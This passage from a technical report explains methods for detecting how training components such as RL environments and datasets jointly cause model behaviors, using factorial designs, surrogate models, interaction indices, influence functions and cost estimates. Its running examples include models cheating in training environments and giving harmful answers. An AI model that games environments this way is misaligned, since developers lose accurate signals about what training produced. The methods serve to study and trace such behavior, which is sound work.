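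If a strict threshold is impractical, a developer can use the first experiment to select a few pairs and then test those in new runs. The correction then needs to cover only the selected pairs, and the new estimates aren't exaggerated by picking the largest ones. The new runs should also vary the components in any aliased triple, because if the developer repeats the same 16 sets, a real joint effect of C, D and E will keep appearing as an interaction between A and B.

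### Effects as potential outcomes

Dasgupta and colleagues define factorial effects without assuming a regression model. Each experimental unit has a potential outcome for every combination of components, and the experiment reveals only one of them. In training, a unit is a planned run with its seed, and its potential outcomes are the results that seed would give on each possible set of components. Each unit therefore has its own second difference, which can't be observed, but randomly assigning sets to units gives an unbiased estimate of the average second difference. *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) extends this framework to fractional designs.

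The definition requires that one run's components do not affect another run's result, and that each combination of components has no hidden versions. To meet the second condition, the developer must keep the training order and the rule for training length (shrink or fill) the same throughout the experiment.

A randomization test that shuffles the results among all the runs checks whether the components have any effect at all. To test an interaction, Dasgupta and colleagues start from a hypothesis that gives every effect a specific value for every unit. They use it to fill in the unobserved outcomes, then repeat the random assignment many times to see how unusual the actual estimate is. In one simulation with 20 units, a standard deviation of 1 and no interaction on average, their estimated two-way effect was 0.36, which is a second difference of 0.72 with a standard error of 0.89.

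### The choice of baseline

So far, each component has been either included or left out. In *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments*, Egami and Imai (2019) consider factors with more than two values. They reanalyze an experiment in which Ugandan voters chose between hypothetical candidates. One factor, the candidate's political record, had seven possible values and no natural baseline. Egami and Imai prove that the relative sizes of conventional interaction effects generally depend on which value is used as the baseline.

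The same problem arises when a developer can repair an environment as well as remove it. Suppose models cheat at these rates:

| Environment A | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 2% | 7% |
| Repaired | 2% | 15% |
| Original | 10% | 35% |

The original version of A has a second difference with B of 35 − 10 − 7 + 2 = 20 points when compared with leaving A out, and 35 − 10 − 15 + 2 = 12 points when compared with the repaired version. The first number is relevant to a developer who would remove A, and the second to one who would repair it.

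Egami and Imai propose the average marginal interaction effect, which is the total effect of a combination minus the effect of each factor averaged over the other factor's values in the experiment. Changing the baseline shifts all the scores equally, so comparisons between combinations don't depend on it. However, the scores depend on how often the experiment used each value.

This measure can be misleading for components that are either present or absent. If each is present in half the runs, the two average effects always add up to v(both) − v(neither), which is also the total effect of the combination. Every pair therefore scores zero against a baseline of neither component, even a pair that causes the behavior only when both are present. The second difference does not have this problem. When each component has only two options, changing the baseline can reverse the second difference's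 sign but doesn't affect its size. Egami and Imai's approach also requires every combination to have some chance of occurring, which rules out fractional designs.

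## Random subsets of components and models fitted to their results

A factorial design prescribes which sets of components to train on, and it works only for certain numbers of runs. A developer can instead draw the sets at random and fit a model to the results:

1. Choose an inclusion probability p. Draw m sets, including each component in each set independently with probability p.
2. Train a model on each set and measure the behavior.
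3. Fit a surrogate, a simple formula that predicts v(S) from the list of components in S. Use most of the runs for the fit, some to choose its settings, and the rest to test its predictions.
4. Compute second differences or an interaction index from the surrogate's predictions.

The developer can use any number of runs and add more later. The same runs work for every behavior the developer measures, with a separate surrogate for each. But random sets balance the components only approximately, so a pair's estimate contains a small, random share of all other effects, whereas in a fractional design it contains a few of them in full.

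### Linear datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, used this procedure to study how image classifiers depend on their training data. Their components were the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They trained 300,000 classifiers, each on a random half of the images, which was feasible because one training took 17 seconds on a single GPU. For each test image, they recorded how strongly each classifier preferred the correct label to the best wrong one, and fitted a linear surrogate:

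v̂(S) = θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + … + θₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if component i is in S and 0 otherwise, and θᵢ is its fitted weight. On new random subsets, the predictions correlated with the actual average outcomes at over 0.99. Ilyas and colleagues also found that removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images would change the prediction for about half of the test images.

A linear surrogate cannot represent a pair effect. Adding component i changes the prediction by θᵢ whichever other components are present, so the predicted second difference is always zero. With p = ½, the weights are the components' main effects. These do not distinguish a jointly needed pair from a redundant one, and they are zero for a pair that cancels.

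Linear surrogates can still reveal that interactions exist. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) shows that the weights depend on the inclusion probability p when components interact. Each weight is p for a jointly needed pair and 1 − p for a redundant pair. A developer could run two batches with different values of p and look for weights that change. This check can miss interactions that offset each other. If A is jointly needed with B for one part of a behavior and redundant with C for another, its weight is p + (1 − p) = 1 at every p.

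### Adding pairwise terms

Adding a term θᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ for every pair lets the surrogate represent pairwise interactions. It then has 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 parameters, which is 232 for 21 environments, 3,241 for 80, and 80,201 for 400. Ordinary least squares needs at least as many runs as parameters. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, can work with fewer runs, but it also shrinks the real interactions.

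With enough runs, θᵢⱼ approaches D̄(p), the pair's average second difference when each other component is present with probability p. At p = ½ this is the Banzhaf interaction index. A pairwise surrogate gives each pair the same second difference in every context, so if the actual difference varies, a fit at p = ½ can be badly wrong about the full mix.

Zhang and colleagues use a kernel surrogate that avoids listing the pairs. It predicts v(S) from the results of similar subsets, where similarity falls exponentially with the number of components in which two subsets differ. They tested it on Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, with ten RL tasks as the components. The rank correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.80, compared with 0.76 for a linear surrogate. This gain is modest, since each figure has a standard deviation of 0.04 over five repetitions. Zhang and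 colleagues fitted the surrogate to outcomes they estimated from gradients instead of retraining.

### Choosing the inclusion probability

Suppose a behavior appears only when k particular components are all present. Adding one of them matters only if the other k − 1 are already there, so its main effect is p^(k−1) times the size of the behavior. A larger p makes this effect bigger, but it also leaves fewer runs without the component to compare against. If results on the same set have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the main effect over m runs is s / √(m p(1 − p)). The squared ratio of effect to standard error is therefore proportional to

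m · p^(2k−1) · (1 − p)

The product p²ᵏ⁻¹(1 − p) is largest at p = 1 − 1/(2k), which is 0.9 for k = 5. The product is then 0.0387, compared with 0.00098 at p = 0.5, so moving from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the number of runs by a factor of about 40.

The table shows how many runs it takes for a component's main effect to be four standard errors from zero. It assumes that the behavior rises by 10 percentage points when its condition is met, that s is also 10 points, and that this noise is the main source of variation.

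| Condition for the behavior | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two components | 256 | 152 | 219 |
| All of three components | 1,024 | 270 | 271 |
| All of five components | 16,384 | 852 | 413 |
| Either of two components | 256 | 1,365 | 17,778 |

When training noise is small, most of the variation in results comes from which other components are in the run, and a high p helps less. With no noise and k = 5, the presence of one component explains about 3% of the variance at p = 0.5 and 16% at p = 0.9, so p = 0.9 needs roughly a fifth as many runs.

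The last row of the table shows the disadvantage of a high p. When p is 0.9, a redundant component almost never makes a difference because a substitute is nearly always present. The best p for a redundant pair is 0.25.

Detecting a pair directly calls for a slightly lower p than detecting one of its members, because the estimate also needs runs that lack both components. At p = 0.9, only one run in a hundred lacks both. By the same reasoning, the best p for a behavior that needs k components is 1 − 1/k, or 0.8 when k = 5.

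### Varying the probability between runs

A developer usually doesn't know how many components a behavior needs or whether they have substitutes. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, faced a similar problem when they planted mislabeled images in a training set. The resulting error persisted when they removed up to half of the data at random, and disappeared only in smaller subsets, somewhere between 10% and 50% of the data. They could not have known this range in advance.

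Their solution is to draw a new probability p for each run from a list of values and include each component with probability p. They call a component's effect, averaged over these values of p, its average marginal effect. If p is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this equals the Shapley value.

An ordinary regression on such runs would give the wrong average. Runs with p near ½ would count more, and the components would be correlated, because a run with a high p contains most of them. Lin and colleagues instead code a component as 1/p when it is present and −1/(1 − p) when it is absent, up to a constant factor. With this coding, the components are uncorrelated and every value of p counts equally. The codes become very large when p is close to 0 or 1, so the range of p has to exclude those values.

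Lin and colleagues estimate only single-component effects, but the coding also works for pairs. Multiplying v by both components' codes and averaging over runs with the same p estimates D̄(p). Averaging D̄(p) over a uniform p gives the Shapley interaction index.

The method also limits false discoveries. For each real component, it adds a fake one to the regression, drawn with the same probability but never used in training. Any effect of a fake component is due to chance, so the fakes show how large a real component's effect must be to count. In one test, 10 of 3,578 contributors to a handwriting dataset had supplied wrong labels. With about 1,900 models, the method found 79% of those 10 on average and flagged no others.

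Components can also be nested, such as environments within task families. In a product-review dataset, Lin and colleagues drew groups of 1,000 users at random, then drew users within those groups. They looked for suspicious groups first, then for individual users within them. After 1,500 models, they had found about 60% of the planted users with almost no false positives, while a search over individual users had not yet found any. Such a hierarchy carries a risk for interactions, because if two environments in the same family are redundant, the family will have an effect even though each environment alone may not.

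In some of their larger experiments, Lin and colleagues saved time by fine-tuning the fully trained model on each subset. This is risky for tracing a behavior, because the fully trained model has already learned from the components that each run is supposed to exclude.

### Interaction degree and tensor rank

A pairwise surrogate fails when a behavior needs many components, and adding a term for every larger group soon becomes impractical. With 24 components, a surrogate with terms for groups of up to three has 2,325 parameters, and raising the limit to six increases that to 190,051. Heidari and colleagues propose tensor network datamodels, which can represent large groups without a separate term for each one.

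They distinguish two kinds of complexity. The interaction degree of v is the size of the largest group with a nonzero Möbius coefficient. Linear surrogates have degree one and pairwise surrogates degree two. The tensor rank (more precisely, the CP rank) is the smallest number R of products needed to write v as

v(S) = Σ (α₁ + β₁z₁)(α₂ + β₂z₂) … (αₙ + βₙzₙ)

where the sum has R terms, each with its own α and β. A behavior that needs all n components has degree n, but it is the single product z₁z₂…zₙ, so its rank is one. A product can also require an absence. If B masks A, then v = z_A(1 − z_B), which again has rank one.

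Their main theorem concerns a model with several abilities, each of which requires its own set of components. Let P₁, …, Pₘ be these required sets and c₁, …, cₘ the positive amounts they contribute:

v(S) = Σ cₐ · [1 if S contains all of Pₐ, otherwise 0]

By the theorem, the degree of v is the size of the largest required set, and its rank is at most m, or exactly m if the sets don't overlap. The rank is at most m because each required set contributes one product of its z's. The degree follows because the contributions are all positive and can't cancel. A sum of products has 2nR parameters, so the number depends on how many harmful combinations exist and not on how many components each one needs.

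Redundancy makes the sum of products longer. In the two-skill example,

v = [1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)] · [1 − (1 − z₃)(1 − z₄)]

which multiplies out to four products. In general, each skill with more than one source doubles the number. A tensor train handles this case better. It puts the components in a fixed order and gives each one two small matrices, one for when it is present and one for when it is absent. Multiplying the chosen matrices from left to right gives v̂(S).

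The size of the matrices limits how much information can pass along the chain. Matrices of size two are enough for the order 1, 2, 3, 4, because the chain carries information about only one skill at a time. The order 1, 3, 2, 4 requires size four, because the chain has to carry information about both skills after the second component. A tensor train therefore works best when substitutes are next to each other.

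### An experiment with 24 components

Heidari and colleagues tested these surrogates on ten sequences from their task of chaining three arithmetic operations. The model can learn each of two operations from any of three interchangeable optional components, and it always learns the third from background data. For each sequence, the ideal v has interaction degree six, CP rank four, and a tensor train with matrices of size two.

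They drew subsets with p = ½, trained a small transformer from scratch on each, and measured the average log-probability of the correct final answer. The table shows the error on 256 new subsets, as a fraction of the variance in their results. The last column shows the typical error, in log-probability, when predicting the outcome of removing all three sources of one operation from the full mix.

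| Surrogate | 256 runs | 512 runs | 1,024 runs | Removing all sources (1,024 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.749 | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| Pairwise | 0.626 | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| Up to triples | 0.669 | 0.510 | 0.342 | 3.87 |
| Kernel | 0.562 | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| Sum of products | 0.490 | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor train | 0.472 | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

The linear surrogate hardly improves with more runs, because its form is wrong. At 1,024 runs, the tensor train's error is about a fifth of the pairwise surrogate's, although those runs cover only 0.006% of the 16.8 million possible subsets. The effect of removing all sources of an operation is harder to predict. The error is 1.40 in log-probability, so the predicted probability is typically off by a factor of four. These removals leave 21 of the 24 components, while the runs used to fit the surrogate contained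 about 12.

The researchers designed this task to have the structure that tensor networks exploit. They also knew which components were substitutes, which a developer usually wouldn't, and used this to suggest an order for the tensor train. They then used the validation runs to choose between that order and a shuffled one. This knowledge cannot explain most of the advantage, though, because the sum-of-products surrogate did nearly as well, and the order does not limit what it can represent. A third, tree-shaped tensor network had an error of 0.766, worse than the linear surrogate, so low rank alone doesn't guarantee a good fit.

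All runs within a replication started from the same initial weights, so the results were probably less noisy than they would have been with independent seeds. The number of training steps was fixed, so adding components reduced the training on each operation, as under the fill rule. All the surrogates corrected for this using the number of components in the run.

### Recovering combinations and interaction scores

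A developer wants to know which components work together, in addition to having accurate predictions of v(S). Heidari and colleagues tested whether surrogates could identify such groups among 12 components, where each sequence required three operations and each operation had two sources. A complete triple contains one source of each operation, so 8 of the 220 possible triples are complete. They ranked all the triples by the size of their predicted third difference in the empty context. None of the runs used for fitting contained exactly three components, so the surrogates predicted the results for triples from those for smaller and larger sets.

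They scored the rankings by average precision, which is 1 if all the complete triples come first and about 0.04 for a random ranking:

| Surrogate | 64 new runs | 96 new runs | 128 new runs | 160 new runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Up to triples | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Kernel | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Tensor train | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

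The tensor train overtook the surrogate with three-way terms after about 100 runs. The pairwise surrogate did no better than chance, as expected, because it has no three-way terms.

A developer may not need accurate interaction scores to find a harmful combination. A reasonable alternative is to rank candidate sets by predicted behavior and then train on the top few. When Heidari and colleagues used the same surrogates to pick the best set of four components, the kernel surrogate, the surrogate with triple terms and the tensor train always ranked a complete set first.

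The researchers also checked surrogates against exact Shapley interaction indices, using eight components and a much simpler learner so they could train on all 256 subsets. Two components taught the same relation A, one taught B, one taught C, and four were distractors. The test question required A, B and C in sequence. If answers were simply right or wrong, the index would be ⅔ for B and C, ⅙ for either source of A paired with B or C, and −⅓ for the pair of A sources.

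The actual outcome was a log-probability, so the exact values differ from these. With 32 runs, the sum of products was about as accurate as the simpler surrogates. With 64 runs, it had the lowest average error of the methods compared, whether for single values, pairs or triples. All these scores came from a single fit. A developer who has a surrogate can compute a different index without more training.

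### Weaker gains on ordinary fine-tuning

Sums of products have a smaller advantage on tasks that Heidari and colleagues did not design around complementary components. In one, they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on documents that associate sports with kinds of music, using ten optional components and 88 different subsets. The linear surrogate explained 58% of the variance on held-out subsets, the pairwise surrogate 57%, a single sum of products 67%, and an average of several sums of products 73%. But the sum of products and a pairwise surrogate each found four of the five pairs that should interact most strongly.

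In another experiment, they fine-tuned a news classifier on every subset of eight components, with six adapter sizes and three seeds, for 4,608 runs in total. With 128 subsets, the median relative error in the Shapley values was 0.33 for the tensor train and 0.36 for the linear surrogate. Across all the subset counts they tried, kernel surrogates and surrogates restricted to small groups did better than tensor networks.

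Pair scores can be inaccurate even when single scores look good. In a task that classifies human activities from sensor data, Heidari and colleagues compared estimates of the Shapley interaction index with exact values for ten components. A linear surrogate predicts that every interaction is zero, so its error of 0.050 is the typical size of the true interactions. The tensor train, fitted to 352 of the 1,024 subsets, had an error of 0.045, so it missed most of the interaction. On another task, with 717 subsets, the kernel surrogate reduced the error from 0.230 to 0.019, while the tensor train reduced it only to 0.062.

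A developer should therefore fit several kinds of surrogate and compare them on held-out runs, which takes almost no compute compared with the training. If a pairwise surrogate predicts results for new subsets as well as a tensor network does, that is evidence that larger groups matter little, at least in the contexts the runs covered.

### Surrogates for reinforcement learning mixtures

Researchers have also fitted surrogates with pairwise terms to RL on language models, but for the proportions of a data mixture and not for the presence or absence of components. Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *MoDoMoDo*, trained a small vision-language model with RL on five datasets, including science questions, geometry problems and object recognition. They predicted test accuracy from the share wᵢ of training examples that came from each dataset:

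ĝ(w) = b + Σ aᵢwᵢ + ½ Σ cᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ

The second sum includes squares and products of different shares. On the project page for *MoDoMoDo*, Liang and Qiu (2025) report that a linear model failed to capture how performance depended on the mixture, whereas the quadratic model also fitted held-out results. The best mixture improved accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks by 5.24% over an equal mix.

When the training budget is fixed, shares of training have an advantage over presence and absence as inputs to a surrogate. In the verbal-tic example, the tic's rate under the fill rule is 30 points times A's share of training. That formula is linear in the shares, so a surrogate fitted to them would not show the dilution caused by B and C as a joint effect.

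However, the individual coefficients are hard to interpret. The shares always add up to 1, so wᵢ² equals wᵢ minus the products of wᵢ with every other share, and different values of a and c can give identical predictions. Only 15 of the 21 coefficients are independent, so a developer should compare predictions for specific mixtures instead of reading cᵢⱼ as an interaction score.

Liang and colleagues started with 11 mixtures: each dataset alone, each set of four in equal shares, and all five in equal shares. These are the add-one and leave-one-out tests plus the full mix, and 11 results are too few to determine 15 coefficients. A developer interested in pairs should also train on two datasets at a time. Training stopped early when a dataset ran out of new examples, so mixtures that drew heavily on a small dataset received less training. The experiment measured accuracy, and although the method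 would apply equally to the rate of a harmful behavior, the results do not show how well a quadratic would fit that rate, particularly if the behavior appears suddenly at some threshold.

### Estimating an index without a surrogate

Every Shapley-type index is a weighted sum of v over all subsets, so a developer can also estimate it by sampling, without assuming any form for v. The older method for the Shapley interaction index samples random orders of the components. Each order gives a second difference only for adjacent pairs. With 21 components, one order covers 20 of the 210 pairs and takes about 40 runs.

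SHAP-IQ, the method of Fumagalli and colleagues, uses every run to estimate the interaction of every pair. For components i and j, it computes a weighted sum of the results, in which a set has a positive weight if it contains both or neither and a negative weight if it contains exactly one. The size of the weight depends on the index and on how many other components the set contains. SHAP-IQ draws sets with known probabilities, divides each weighted result by its set's probability, and averages. If enough runs are available, it evaluates all of the smallest and largest sets instead of sampling them. The estimate is unbiased, and its standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples.

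Fumagalli and colleagues tested SHAP-IQ on the effects of individual words on a language model's output and of image regions on a classifier's output. It was clearly more accurate than sampling random orders of the components for both the Shapley interaction and Shapley-Taylor indices. For Faith-Shap, a weighted regression did better on the language model, while SHAP-IQ did better on an artificial function with 30 components. They conclude that no method is best in every case. They used up to 16,384 evaluations, which is practical when each evaluation only hides a few words, but not when each one requires training a model.

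With few runs, direct sampling is imprecise because the other components' effects act as noise. In the two-skill example, the Banzhaf index of components 1 and 3 is ¼. A direct estimate multiplies each run's result by +4 or −4 and averages the products. Even if training is perfectly reproducible, 100 random runs give a standard error of 0.30, which is larger than the index. A surrogate of the right form reduces this error because it accounts for most of the variation that the other components cause.

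Direct estimates are better when the surrogate's form is wrong, because more runs do not remove the resulting error. They are also better when the developer can choose an estimator suited to one index. In the news-classifier experiment, KernelSHAP, a standard method for estimating Shapley values, had a median error of 0.12, compared with 0.33 for the tensor train. KernelSHAP gives the most weight to very small and very large sets, which matter a lot for Shapley values but are rare in a random sample. For Banzhaf values, which depend mainly on medium-sized sets, the tensor train had an error of 0.16, compared with 0.23 for a dedicated estimator.

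A developer can also combine a surrogate with direct estimation. Because the indices are linear, the index of v equals the index of the surrogate v̂ plus the index of the remainder v − v̂. The surrogate's index requires no sampling, and the developer can estimate the remainder's index directly from new runs. The combined estimate is unbiased even if the surrogate is wrong. If the surrogate leaves 7% of the variance unexplained, as the tensor train did with 24 components, the standard error of the direct estimate falls to about a quarter of what it would be without the surrogate.

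## How the cost grows with the order of interaction

Finding an interaction takes compute for the training runs and for calculating scores from their results. The number of runs depends on the number of components and the order of the interaction. The compute per run depends mostly on the size of the model and the length of training. The compute for calculating scores rarely matters when the results come from real training runs.

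### Counting runs

Computing an interaction index exactly requires v(S) for every subset of the n components, which takes 2ⁿ runs. That is about a million runs for 20 components and 10¹⁵ for 50. Studying pairs in only one context takes far fewer. To get every pair's second difference in the full mix, a developer trains on all the components, on every set that lacks one of them, and on every set that lacks two. These 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 runs give the external index of every pair. Adding the sets that lack three components covers the triples, and so on.

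| Components | Pairs | Triples | Quadruples | Runs for all pairs | Runs up to triples | Runs up to quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 4,845 | 211 | 1,351 | 6,196 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 | 230,300 | 1,276 | 20,876 | 251,176 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 1,313,400 | 64,684,950 | 20,101 | 1,333,501 | 66,018,451 |

Ten times as many components means about 100 times as many pairs, but over 13,000 times as many quadruples.

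The computation also grows with the order. Fitting a surrogate with a term for every pair of 200 components means solving about 20,000 equations, which a GPU can do in seconds. With terms for every group of up to four components, the matrix of equations would have about 4 × 10¹⁵ entries and take up 35 petabytes. That fit would also require at least 66 million training runs, which are a tighter limit than the computation.

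### Noise at higher orders

The joint effect of k components in one context is a k-way difference, which adds and subtracts the results for all 2ᵏ subsets of the group. In a balanced design with N runs, each result is a mean over N/2ᵏ runs and has a variance of 2ᵏs²/N, where s is the standard deviation of a single run's result. The 2ᵏ variances add up to 4ᵏs²/N, so the standard error is 2ᵏs/√N. Each additional component doubles the standard error, so keeping it constant takes four times as many runs.

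The table assumes that s, the standard deviation between runs on the same set, is 5 percentage points. In the last column, a 20-point effect would be four standard errors from zero.

| Order | Sets in one difference | Error with one run per set | Error with 64 runs | Runs for an error of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 14.1 | 5.0 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 256 |
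| 5 | 32 | 28.3 | 20.0 | 1,024 |

If s is 30 points, as it could be when only some runs learn to cheat, every number in the last column is 36 times as large. A five-way difference would then take almost 37,000 runs.

These figures assume that all sets are equally noisy, which is too pessimistic for some behaviors. Suppose a model misbehaves only after training on all five components. The other 31 sets then give zero every time, and only the complete set adds noise. One run per set gives an error of 5 points instead of 28.3, so 32 runs are as precise as 1,024 would be if all sets were equally noisy. A developer can't know this in advance but will see it in the first results.

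Testing more groups also raises the threshold for significance. With the Bonferroni correction and 200 components, an estimate must be about 4.7 standard errors from zero for a pair and 6.2 for a quadruple. Going from pairs to quadruples, this higher threshold multiplies the number of runs needed by 1.7, compared with 16 for the extra noise.

A developer who tests all pairs in the full mix can reduce the noise efficiently by repeating the runs that many pairs share. With 20 components and one run per set, each pair's second difference has a standard error of 10 points. Repeating all 211 runs, for a total of 422, lowers the error to 7.1. Training ten times each on the full mix and every leave-one-out set, but only once on each set that lacks two components, lowers it to 5.7 with 400 runs.

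### How many environments real runs use

The number of components depends on what counts as one. *Nemotron 3 Super* lists 21 environments and 37 RL datasets, which form 210 and 666 pairs respectively. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a team of agents, using 147 environments, which form 10,731 pairs. The run used only 30,509 of their roughly 2.2 million tasks.

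*LegoEnv* (2026) describes RL on 1,516 environments, which would make over a million pairs. But the researchers selected these environments by how often a teacher model solved each one in eight attempts, so each is closer to what others call a task. The research group Epoch AI defines an environment by the actions a model can take in it, and under that definition one environment can hold many tasks.

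The structure of training can reduce the number of pairs to test. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes three specialist models, for science and math, coding and tool use, and helpfulness and safety, which the company then combined into one. If 60 environments were split evenly among three specialists, only 570 of the 1,770 pairs would be in the same RL run. Environments in different specialists could still interact when the developer combines the models.

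### What a run costs

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, prices an H100 GPU at $2 an hour. After the first release, the team continued its best RL run on the 32-billion-parameter model for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. The extension alone took 112,896 GPU-hours, which cost about $226,000 at that price.

Smaller runs cost much less:

- *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports 1,223 GPU-hours for the main RL stage of a 30-billion-parameter model.
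- *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 763 for a run of 40 steps.
- *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports 240 to 288 per run for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.
- *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) describes a project with over 240 small RL runs, at an average of about $100 each.

The table shows what it would cost to train once on every set needed for all pairs in the full mix, which takes 232 runs for 21 environments and 10,879 for 147. The costs use the $2 price for every GPU, although some runs used newer H200s.

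| Type of run | Cost per run | All pairs of 21 environments | All pairs of 147 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiment | $100 | $23,000 | $1.1 million |
| 8-billion-parameter model | $576 | $134,000 | $6.3 million |
| 30-billion-parameter Cantonese model | $2,446 | $567,000 | $27 million |
| 21-day run on Olmo's 32-billion-parameter model | $226,000 | $52 million | $2.5 billion |

At the same price, training the original 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think cost about $2.75 million in total, from pre-training to the final evaluation. Testing all pairs of 21 environments with runs of the longest kind would therefore cost 19 times as much as making the model. Olmo's cluster of 1,024 GPUs could do four such runs at a time, so the 232 runs would take more than three years.

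The real total would be higher. With one run per set, each second difference has an error of 10 points even if s is only 5. Some runs also fail. For *CantoneseLLM v2*, failed attempts added 775 GPU-hours to the 1,697 that the RL stage otherwise took. The largest developers' runs probably take more compute. Each step of multi-environment RL for *Nemotron 3 Super* used 4,096 answers of up to 64,000 tokens, and the batch size for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* was twice as large, at 8,192.

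At $100 a run, the experiment is affordable. Testing all pairs of 21 environments would take about as many runs as the chain-of-thought project, which trained three seeds of each configuration. But most developers want to know about a much larger model. They can either estimate the results of large runs without doing them, or train small models and hope that the same interactions occur in large ones.

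### Pair effects from gradients

Influence functions estimate how removing training data would change a model, using only the model trained on everything. The usual version gives each example a score and adds the scores up, so it predicts no interactions. Heo and colleagues add a term for pairs. Suppose there are M training examples, and let f be a smooth measure of the behavior, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer. The estimate works as follows:

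1. For each example i, compute uᵢ = H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ, where ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the example's loss and H is the curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) of the training loss. Removing the example moves the model's weights by about uᵢ/M.
2. For a component A with many examples, add these up to get u_A. Removing A moves the weights by about u_A/M.
3. Approximate the resulting change in f by its slope and its curvature, H_f. This gives (1/M)∇f·u_A + (1/2M²) u_AᵀH_f u_A.
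4. To get the interaction of A and B, take the change from removing both and subtract the changes from removing each alone. Everything cancels except (1/M²) u_AᵀH_f u_B.

The result estimates the external index of A and B, which is their second difference when all other components are present. Once a developer has computed u and H_f u for each component, each pair takes only one dot product.

Heo and colleagues tested their estimator on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network. They removed groups of similar examples, retrained from scratch, and compared the change in test loss with their estimates. Their estimator had the highest rank correlation with the true changes in all six settings, up to 0.67 higher than that of ordinary influence functions. This shows that the pair term carries information about the total effect of removing a group,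 but the comparison doesn't test the accuracy of the estimate for any single pair.

They also used the method to select data for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven tasks, they chose 13,534 examples from a pool of about 270,000. The fine-tuned models scored 66.9 on average, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 57.3 for the same procedure without the pair term. The pair term helps here by avoiding redundant examples, so these results don't test how well the method finds complementary components.

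### What the pair term leaves out

The estimate assumes that the weight changes from removing A and B add together, so all of the interaction it measures comes from the curvature of f. It misses any effect that training on A has on what the model learns from B.

Samyadeep Basu, Xuchen You and Soheil Feizi (2020) had earlier tried to capture this by approximating the weight change itself to second order. When Heo and colleagues added this correction to ordinary influence functions, the results were unstable. Adding it to their own estimator either made little difference or substantially reduced accuracy. They explain that in networks whose loss has many minima, the trained weights need not change smoothly as an example's weight changes, so a second-order approximation of the trained weights is unreliable. They add that Basu and colleagues also reported worse performance on nonlinear models.

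Both methods are also local: they extrapolate from the fully trained model. This is reasonable for removing a few examples but risky for removing a whole environment. Suppose the log-odds of a harmful answer are 2 after training on the full mix, which is a rate of 88%. Removing either A or B lowers the log-odds by 3, and removing both lowers them by 6. The rate is 27% without one of them and 2% without both, so the second difference is 88 − 27 − 27 + 2 = +36 points. The curvature of the rate at 88% gives an estimate of −72 points, which is too large and has the wrong sign. This happens because the rate levels off near both 0% and 100%, but a local estimate at 88% reflects only the bend near 100%.

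### Estimating many retrainings at once

Zhang and colleagues extrapolate from the starting model instead of the fully trained one. Their kernel surrogate needs results for many subsets, which they estimate without training on each subset. They assume that training changes each of the model's outputs in proportion to that output's gradient at the start. Finding the best weights for a subset then becomes a logistic regression with the gradients as inputs. They need to compute the gradients only once, and after compressing them with a random projection, they can solve the regression for each subset in a few seconds on ordinary processors.

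The assumption held up well in their tests, with average output errors of 1.0% for an image classifier, 2.4% for a small transformer doing modular arithmetic, and 0.4% for RL on robot tasks. They also report errors below 2% for language models with up to 34 billion parameters, but those tests changed the examples in the prompt, not the weights. Small errors can matter more for interactions than for outputs. If each of four results near 60 is off by 2%, the second difference can be off by almost 5 points.

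On the Meta-World robot tasks, influence functions reached a rank correlation of 0.71 with the actual results, compared with 0.80 for the kernel surrogate and 0.76 for the linear one. These figures are limited evidence about pairs. Zhang and colleagues drew 50 subsets, each containing exactly seven of the ten tasks, and fitted the surrogate to 40 of them. A second difference compares sets of three different sizes, so a surrogate could rank these subsets well and still get the interactions wrong.

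### Cheaper scores for whole subsets

Other methods simplify further to handle pre-training data. In *GRASP*, Min, Chen and Li (2026) predict the value of a subset by adding up its examples' relevance to the target and subtracting a penalty for examples that push the model in the same direction. They tested this by retraining language models with 50 million parameters on different subsets. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.36, compared with 0.17 for the best existing method they tested. Once the model's features are stored, GRASP scores 100,000 subsets in five seconds.

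GRASP's penalty depends on the training examples and not on the behavior, apart from an overall scale, so two datasets that are redundant for one behavior are redundant for all. This conflicts with the results for insecure code and benign chat data, where the second difference was negative for one behavior and positive for another. Heo and colleagues' pair term avoids the problem because it uses the curvature of the behavior being measured.

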